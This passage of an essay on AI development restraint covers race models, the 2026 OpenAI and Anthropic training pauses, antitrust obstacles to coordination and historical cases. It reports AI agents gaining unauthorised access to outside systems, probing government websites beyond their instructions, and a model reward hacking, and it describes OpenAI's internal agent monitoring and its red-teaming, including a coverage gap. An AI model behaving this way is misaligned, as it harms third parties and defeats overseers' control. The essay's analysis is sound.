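| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More hostility raises the risk, and so do more teams, with one exception. If skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many others. With µ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

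More surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to take more risks. This complicates the usual case for openness, since publishing how capable an AI system is may speed up a race. The model doesn't cover publishing safety methods, because teams in it can't share them.

### Where the model fits

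Parts of the model describe 2026 well. A handful of companies are close together, careful testing takes time, and each company can measure its rivals' released models. The model predicts that a leader will keep few precautions when its lead is only a few months. It also predicts that a leader will use its lead for safety until the lead runs out, which is almost exactly the first promise in Anthropic's appendix.

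But AI companies compete repeatedly, not in a single race. A company that comes second in one round still sells its product and competes again a few months later. That makes restraint easier than in the model, since developers can see whether rivals held back last time and respond. Safety also isn't purely a handicap, because customers, courts and regulators punish dangerous products. Anthropic says it put its level 3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

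Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in reality any company with a sufficiently dangerous AI system could cause one. Every team in the model also knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real developers disagree about the risk, and those who underestimate it will take fewer precautions than the model predicts.

Hostility in the model also differs from Anthropic's stated worry, which is that a rival's AI wouldn't be safe. It measures how much a team would dislike a rival's AI that worked safely. Two companies with Anthropic's worry could reduce it by showing each other their precautions, but that wouldn't reduce hostility between teams that simply hate to lose.

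### Making it easier to cooperate

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield start from that possibility in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can lead companies to spend too little on safety, but they treat this as a collective action problem whose outcome depends on conditions people can change. A company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to, if everyone gains a lot from cooperating, and if everyone suffers when nobody cooperates. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.

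The less a company would lose by pausing alone, the less it needs to trust its rival to pause too. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets −2. If only one pauses, it gets −5 and the other gets 8. A company should then pause only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to pause too. If the loss from pausing alone shrinks from −5 to −3, perhaps because customers stay loyal to a careful company, that threshold falls to about 33%, even though the other company is no more trustworthy than before.

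Askell and her co-authors recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems, opening AI development to more outside oversight, and rewarding companies that meet high standards. Safety frameworks helped correct false beliefs and open development to oversight, because each company could read about the others' intentions. But now that Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause, a rival that had believed it would stop at a certain point has less reason to believe the next such promise, from Anthropic or anyone else.

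Outside oversight matters most for Anthropic's remaining commitments. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' safeguards only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with comparable models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Companies rarely let rivals inspect their security or unreleased models, so Anthropic might never have the evidence that would oblige it to wait, even if every competitor were careful.

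## The training pauses and the call for a common slowdown in 2026

People outside the AI companies asked for a pause more than three years before any leading company announced one. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly.

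More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading lab stopped and no government intervened. Elon Musk, who also signed, announced his own AI company that July. Few signatories had a training run to give up, and no lab offered to stop first, which in Granovetter's terms means that none had a threshold of zero.

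Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, and they had little ability to deceive people or attack computers. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

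He has a point about the research, but the letter's signatories did propose how to use the six months. They wanted the labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They also wanted governments to build capable regulators. Amodei now asks for much the same things. That work could have started without better models, and an early start would have helped in 2026, when the companies had to work out their rules after problems had begun.

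### The staff statement

By 2026 many of the people asking for a slowdown worked at AI companies. On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if needed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees signed it. The signatories included Amodei, two of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours.

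This request was easier to sign than the one in 2023 because it set no date and stopped no training run. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which Carlsmith also wants governments and companies to develop, but did not say when anyone should use it. A mechanism that covers every company also means that none of them has to fear stopping alone. An executive's signature is therefore good evidence that the executive wants collective rules, but weak evidence of what the company would give up without them.

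That summer, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in a series of incidents. These incidents prompted both the concern and the pauses that followed. Some people in the industry credited the statement for the pauses. It may have helped, but OpenAI had begun shutting down risky research immediately after its own incident, so the incidents alone might have been enough.

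### OpenAI halts some of its training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and it gave no date for starting the large one.

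Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. Besides the summer's incident, the company was responding to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy. According to Fortune, OpenAI had committed in that framework to pausing development once a model reached that level.

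OpenAI's written promise to stop seems to have had some effect, six months after Anthropic withdrew its own. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence when it could easily have waited for more. But it did less than the promise suggests. It continued some Astra training under tighter security and held many other Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off their safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute concluded that the result supported the Critical rating.

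OpenAI used the pause partly to extend its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system alerts staff if it finds a likely breach of an important security boundary. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

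OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the same chips have to do both, every 100 units of research require another 20 for monitoring, which is a sixth of the total. A company that keeps monitoring may therefore slow down more over a year than one that pauses for two weeks and then carries on as before.

Outsiders could not have learned from OpenAI's announcement alone how much the company needed these changes. OpenAI wrote in August that its earlier monitoring had focused especially on internal use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. But the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs when researchers from METR and Redwood Research began three weeks of testing it, according to METR's October report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. These accounts are hard to reconcile.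 The rules OpenAI described in August require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, just after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI had finished GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December, so it had probably resumed at least some training by then, unless it had completed that model before the second pause.

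### Anthropic's own pause

Anthropic disclosed its pause on 31 August, after most of it was over. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. It also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of those models, and briefly stopped its own. By the end of August it had restarted both kinds of test and most of the reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitoring system.

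The disclosure was awkward for Anthropic because Axios had reported on 19 August the company's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's pause began after the July incidents and lasted several weeks, so it was probably still under way or had only just ended when the company took that position. Anthropic could reply that it had stopped only some training environments, not training as a whole. But *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) treats the disclosure as a change from what the company had said before.

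Disclosing the pause late also limited what it could achieve. In a stag hunt, each company needs to know that the others are holding back. A pause that rivals hear about afterwards can't reassure them while they decide whether to race, though it may make them more willing to pause next time.

Anthropic had slowed some of its work before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to win rewards without doing its tasks. In April it stopped all changes to its main reinforcement learning environments for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. In that time, staff found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put each faulty one back only after fixing it. The April pause is a better answer to Amodei's question about extra time than anything in his essay, because it shows what a company did with a month and what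 it found.

The company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and its product teams paused most new features. Those measures probably reduced its sales or slowed its research, though Anthropic gives no estimate. It could take them without anyone else's agreement, and it calls decisions like these pacing "within a company". It uses pacing "across the field" to mean setting up processes that guard against a race to the bottom, which it says requires coordination between government and industry.

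### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September based a plan on this distinction. He argues that caution within each company is no longer enough, for two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it is helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

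He does not propose to halt training. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. His three steps depend on progressively more people:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this regardless of what others did, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the rest.
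2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He writes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

The first step is meant to make other promises believable, including those in Anthropic's scaling policy that depend on what rivals do. It does not slow anything by itself. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

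That step spread quickly. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* explains that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Amodei would count this as an example of the race to the top. He may be partly right, but OpenAI had already brought in outside investigators in the summer, before he published his essay, so it might have made these agreements anyway.

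Leaders at rival companies OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, also spoke publicly in favour of slowing down. But when Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver of competition law so that the companies could discuss safety, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was closer to Amodei's view. According to Outlook Business, he argued that AI laboratories can't deal with the risks alone and need common standards and more cooperation with governments.

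### Why agreeing to slow down can be illegal

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

American competition law can allow a company to do something alone but forbid it from agreeing with a competitor to do the same. A bakery may close on Sundays whenever it likes. If the only two bakeries in town agree that both will close on Sundays, customers lose the choice that competition would have given them, and the bakers may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict about agreements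 between competitors to limit output, and a deal to release models more slowly or to train weaker ones could closely resemble such an agreement.

Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against members competing on price, which the society defended by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because antitrust law rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public, and anyone who wants an exception has to ask Congress. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making an uncomfortably similar argument.

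Businesses may still watch one another and decide separately to slow down, because similar behaviour alone doesn't prove an agreement. They may also lobby together for a law that slows everyone. The staff statement asked for government help, which is legally much safer than asking the companies to make a pact.

Promises that depend on a rival carry more legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, for using a public call with analysts to set out the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled. A chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if a competitor does could face a similar complaint. Companies therefore face the least legal risk when they slow down alone, which puts them at the greatest disadvantage, and more risk when they make agreements that would reduce that disadvantage.

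The subscribers' case looks weak on the public facts. The companies paused different work at different times and kept releasing models. Amodei had also written publicly that some coordination would need government support, which suggests the companies had not already made a secret deal. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, because defending it is expensive and a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused.

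Amodei and Altman may both be right about the waiver. Companies can usually share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour without harming competition, so that work can go ahead now. But limiting how fast each company may advance reduces competition. In *AI & Antitrust*, published in November by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let the companies protect their profits in the name of safety, so it would be better for lawmakers or a regulator to set the limits than for the companies to choose them.

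### The White House and China

The US government has encouraged some of this coordination but has rejected a slowdown. In late September President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate safety efforts. Condon reports that Trump later told journalists that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". Amodei welcomed a plan for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other through a hotline. The hotline could stop an accident from getting worse, but it would not slow research.

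The administration went further on outside oversight. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. That helps his first step, though he had asked for evaluators to be required, which is stronger than advocating them. It does little for his second step unless the government is willing to set limits on speed or let the companies agree on them.

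### The statements of 30 November

Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. The same day, his company, Anthropic, announced another delay, putting off training its latest model by at least six weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

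Some reports describe this as a delay to the model's release, others as a delay to its training. If a company delays only the release, its own researchers can still use the finished model to build the next one, which they can't do while training is delayed.

In the essay, Amodei proposes a US law that would require frontier AI developers to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from fully running its own improvement, and would slow progress at the frontier more generally. He still rejects stopping altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe otherwise.

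That last promise depends only on Anthropic's judgment, and the essay gives no test for deciding when building safely has become impossible. The company's current scaling policy is just as vague about when it would pause.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal that day. *People must remain in control of the future* argues for continuing to build smarter AI but also for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI presents this as a starting point for shared safety standards. Such a limit would go further than a slowdown, which only postpones capabilities, because some capabilities would never be built, or at least not until people could keep up. But it would work only if every developer capable of exceeding the limit accepted it, and somebody would have to decide how to compare an AI system's ability with people's.

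A speed limit based on computing power alone would miss much of what Amodei wants to slow. Many laws identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. But on 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than extra computing power had.

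By early December, what each company had done on its own looked quite different from what it wanted everyone to do.

| | What it did alone | What it wants others to join |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks; let in embedded evaluators; delayed its latest model by at least six weeks | A US law with speed limits; common standards among companies in democracies; coordination with China |
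| OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest run; paused training again in September; let in outside assessors | Shared safety standards, including limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people |

Neither company made its pauses conditional on what its rivals did. Each pause was to end when the company was satisfied with its safeguards. The lasting limits, which would burden the companies much more, all depend on governments or competitors.

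### How much time a delay buys

Delaying one model postpones dangerous AI by much less than the length of the delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that a six-week delay in training delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. If developers consistently waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, the group estimates that one of its milestones would arrive about two weeks later and another about four weeks later.

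The group's model of AI progress assumes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over more of AI research, making it faster and producing better AI systems. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra AI workers can't speed up research without limit. On these assumptions, delaying an AI system slows later progress mainly because researchers have to work without its help during the delay.

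Delaying a new model by six weeks can set a company's research back by only a few days. Suppose that the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, a figure invented for this example. Without the new model for 42 days, the company would lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. This result holds only if everything else continues during the delay. Researchers keep improving their algorithms, the company keeps installing chips, and the delayed training run starts from a better design than it would have had six weeks earlier. If the company instead stopped all its research for six weeks, it would lose close to six weeks of progress.

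This also explains why the 14-day rule slows progress more despite being shorter. It applies to every new model, so the losses accumulate, and they grow as each model contributes more to research than the one before. For the same reason, a company that wants to slow progress should restrict not only the training of its next model but also the use of new models in its research.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. If six-week delays gained 2.5 days each and added up, it would take about 150 of them to gain a year. Anthropic's unilateral steps gain so little time that his case for pacing depends almost entirely on the law and agreements he wants.

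These estimates concern only dates, but a pause can make people safer without changing them. OpenAI improved its monitoring and Anthropic repaired faulty training environments, and those improvements would matter even if the next model arrived on schedule. Two weeks spent on better safeguards could help a lot if the main danger comes from one company's badly trained agents in the next few months. If it comes from AI systems far more capable than today's, researchers may need years, which no company has yet offered them.

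### Too little, too convenient, or a gift to China

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project think the companies are doing too little. The group's estimates support them on timing, because a delay of two or three days is negligible next to the danger Amodei describes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan quotes, welcomed the summer's pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He added that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally.

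Other critics think the pauses serve the companies. Gizmodo argued that Anthropic and OpenAI could look like champions of safety without taking much initiative, and singled out Anthropic's carefully hedged wish for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public when they announced their summer pauses. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November, its shares rose, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do the company much harm. They may even have liked it, since causing a disaster would make the company less valuable.

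The rise in the share price weakens the claim that Anthropic made a real sacrifice, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because a company can benefit from a pause and still be right to take it. Some earlier measures are better evidence of sacrifice. Anthropic moved engineers away from products in the spring, and OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research". The objection is more serious for the proposed rules than for the pauses, because a leading company could help write rules on the pace of development that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet, and then present its protection from competition as a safety measure.

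The China objection comes from people who think the companies are already doing too much. They argue that any delay by American developers helps Chinese developers, who won't slow down in return. Trump made this argument in September, and Amodei accepts much of it. He wants to keep controls on chip exports to China, and the first reason he gives against a full pause is fear of authoritarian states.

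The objection is weak against anything the companies have done so far. If a six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, it can't give China much more time than that. The objection is much stronger against a slowdown long enough to satisfy Häggström and Lifland. If the United States gave up a year of progress and China did not, the American lead might disappear, and American companies would have less reason to keep their own limits. A long slowdown would need limits that each country could verify the other was keeping, but so far the two governments have agreed to little more than sharing information and coordinating on safety.

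## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the training pauses of 2026 with the six earlier cases. GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview count as one case but have separate rows, because OpenAI wanted time for discussion and Anthropic wanted time for repairs.

| Case | What they declined | Stage | Who else could build it | Who followed | How long it held | Cost | Law afterwards |
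|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Research | A few laboratories | All scientists working openly | Seven months, longer for the riskiest work | A short delay | No US national law; conditions on NIH grants |
| Face search, 2011 | Google's tool for naming strangers | Release | Few companies in 2011, start-ups by 2016 | Facebook | No announced end, but FindFace launched after five years | Unknown | EU ban on scraping faces in 2025; no US national law |
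| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model | Release | More than five groups within six months | Hugging Face, AI21 Labs, the makers of Grover | Nine months, but a replica appeared after six | Little | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | General access | Release | OpenAI, within five weeks to three months | OpenAI, at the government's request | Nine weeks; limits on cyber skills continue | Delayed sales; up to $100 million in free use | None; export controls and a voluntary framework |
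| Chatbots and companions, 2025 | Erotica (Microsoft); open-ended chat for minors (Character.AI) | Sale | Any chatbot company | OpenAI and Meta, partly and under pressure | About a year so far | Little for Microsoft; under 10% of Character.AI's users | None on adult erotica; California had already acted on minors |
| Military uses, 2018 and 2026 | Maven and weapons (Google); mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Anthropic) | Use | Several rivals | Nobody in 2018; OpenAI partly in 2026 | Nearly seven years at Google; still in place at Anthropic | For Anthropic, a contract worth up to $200 million and months in court | None |
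| Promise to pause, 2023 | Training models that Anthropic couldn't make safe enough | Training | A handful of companies | Eleven companies published similar frameworks | 29 months, with no announced pause | Work on safeguards | California and New York require frameworks, but not pauses |
| Training pauses, 2026 | Some training runs and environments | Training | A handful of companies | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Weeks at a time | By one estimate, two or three days of progress for a six-week delay | None yet |

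American legislators came closer to regulating recombinant DNA than the table suggests. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after biologists lobbied against it. Senator Edward Kennedy's plan for a national commission failed in a House committee.

The range for Mythos Preview depends on which OpenAI model counts as its equal. The longer figure is for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on 13 May Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found GPT-5.5 comparable, and that anyone could already use it. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three for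 GPT-5.5. It also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before.

### Four explanations

Restraint should be easier when few people can build a technology, because they can watch one another and notice a breach, though this doesn't give anyone a reason to hold back. Recombinant DNA fits this pattern best. Face search fits it too, since Google's refusal mattered less once start-ups could do the same work. Anthropic's promise to pause counts against the pattern. Only a handful of companies could train a frontier model in 2026, yet Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected some of them to be careless.

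A small group can also change its mind quickly. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) describes a taboo among climate scientists against research into geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and two years later the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

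A narrow commitment that outsiders can check should also help. The best evidence is Anthropic's scaling policy, which contained both a clear commitment and a blurry one. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and that practice spread and became law. Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training if a model was about to become too dangerous, a condition outsiders could hardly check. The comparison is useful because the company and period are the same, but publishing a document is also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so clarity may not explain the different outcomes.

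GPT-2 counts against this explanation. The line was clear, because people either could download the full model or couldn't. Two students understood it but disagreed with it, so they released a copy.

Developers may not be able to decline some AI capabilities on their own. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly comes as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. A developer can't easily decline that skill without declining the improvements. It may also be hard to check whether developers are showing restraint. Korzekwa points out that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

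The third explanation is that somebody could enforce the restraint. Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from minors fits best, since the company acted while facing lawsuits, regulators' questions and a bill in Congress. The military case counts against it, because the Pentagon held the most power and used it to punish restraint, yet Anthropic has kept its two limits.

An enforcer therefore helps only if it wants the restraint. Korzekwa explains that safety regulators often do, because people blame them when a product they approved goes wrong, give them little credit when it goes well, and rarely notice the good products they rejected. A military customer has a different incentive because it benefits from what it buys.

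Even a law may do little if nobody enforces it. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty, took effect a month after the Asilomar conference. The Soviet Union joined it and went on developing biological weapons, so the treaty restrained that programme no better than the scientists' appeal did.

Finally, the public may already have been uneasy, which best fits the case of face search. Hill (2021), in *Clearview AI scraped the internet to build a facial-recognition tool*, writes that Clearview's founders had worried about how people would react, and that "an immense backlash ensued" when the public found out. But such unease can fade. The Information's *Meta Renews Work on Facial Recognition Tech as Privacy Worries Fade* links Meta's return to the technology partly to less aggressive regulators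 in Washington. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026, a month after Meta removed face recognition code from its glasses app, its technology chief confirmed that it was exploring several uses for the feature, including helping people with poor sight.

The recombinant DNA case is evidence against public unease as an explanation, because the scientists raised the alarm themselves. Paul Berg thought this was an advantage. He writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that they settled the issue before "an entrenched, intransigent and chronic opposition developed". He doubted that a conference like Asilomar would work for embryonic stem cells or genetically modified crops, where commercial interests are at stake and people's ethical and religious convictions conflict. If he is right, a conference of AI companies might agree on how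 to handle software flaws but probably not on erotica.

None of the four explains the timing of the 2026 training pauses, which followed the summer's security incidents. Korzekwa calls such events "warning shots". Opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, but he can't tell how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a good example. OpenAI's case is clearer because OpenAI reacted to its own incident immediately.

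Most of those who held back gave up little by doing so, and this fits the table better than any of the four explanations. Microsoft's business customers had little use for erotica, and molecular biologists could carry on with most of their work. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the main exception. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether developers would give up a capability that earned them a large share of their revenue.

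### Buying time and changing minds

A refusal can postpone a capability or change what people accept, and it can do either without the other. Mythos Preview is the clearest case of delay alone. Restricting it gave defenders time to fix software flaws, but Anthropic never argued that AI shouldn't find them. By contrast, Anthropic's promise to pause helped change what rivals and legislators expect a developer to publish, though it led to no announced pause.

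Berg's first, private refusal neither delayed experiments nor changed what people accepted. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how rapid breakthroughs overtook his group's 1971 halt, including a discovery by one of his graduate students, Janet Mertz, that made joining DNA much simpler. The public moratorium three years later delayed some experiments, but it also made gene splicing more acceptable. Berg believes the scientists won the public's trust, partly because journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants at Asilomar and could criticise what they heard.

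James Watson and John Tooze's 1981 history of the recombinant DNA controversy, quoted in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, covers the "almost eight years" from the first calls for a moratorium to a worldwide industry. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regret supporting the halt, but it probably served his field better than he thought. An AI company could likewise pause now and find it easier to get permission for faster work later. That would be good if the danger turned out to be small, as it did with recombinant DNA, but bad if the pause reassured people without making the models safer.

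Attitudes did change in the GPT-2 case, but the change was fragile. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) describes a student who reportedly reproduced the model with computing power from Google and then withheld his copy, partly to set a norm for later releases. The paper argues that norms among developers are inadequate as self-regulation, and the Brown students' release supports that argument.

The best test of whether minds have changed is whether rivals also hold back once they can build the capability and the law allows it. Google's withdrawal from Maven fails this test, because its main rivals kept working for the military.

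### Technologies that nobody built

Wider historical surveys can show whether restraint is as rare as people assume, but the answer depends on how researchers choose their cases. Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay collects a broad range of publicly documented candidates, some of which involve no decision to hold back. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, and electric cars lost their equal share of the American market in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. Other cases are closer to restraint. Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, and the bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

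AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, uses a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading related work, then choose a promising one to investigate. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases, with rough estimates of what people gave up:

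- **Geoengineering:** $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. Scientists and environmental groups have opposed even the experiments it would need.
- **Nuclear power:** $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, in countries that restricted it.
- **Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers:** $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

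The list also names plausible cases that nobody at AI Impacts had investigated, including airships, fracking and recreational drugs.

Both surveys began with technologies that people seemed to have held back, so they can show that restraint happens, but not how often or which conditions cause it. Finding that eight in ten abandoned technologies had faced public opposition, for example, would mean little if eight in ten successful ones had faced it too. The seven cases in the table have a similar flaw, because each became well known through an announcement, a leak or a lawsuit.

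Early refusals are especially hard to find. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examined 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of incidents from 2016 to 2025. Developers or users had dropped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. The database is a poor guide to how often companies reject an idea early, because a system that nobody builds can't cause an incident and so seldom enters it. The 28 practitioners who answered the paper's survey supplied 12 further cases of abandoned development.

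Even when a case comes to light, people can misread it in two ways. Maas warns that they often decide afterwards that the technology was never viable, and so overlook a real decision to hold back. The opposite mistake is to credit conscience when developers had little to gain by going ahead. Korzekwa considers this the biggest reason to doubt AI Impacts' own examples. Faster vaccines would have been very valuable to society, for instance, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have captured much of that value. Google's face search can be misread in both ways. People can dismiss it because a tool with 50% accuracy was never much of a product, or they can credit Google's restraint for the full five years that passed before FindFace.

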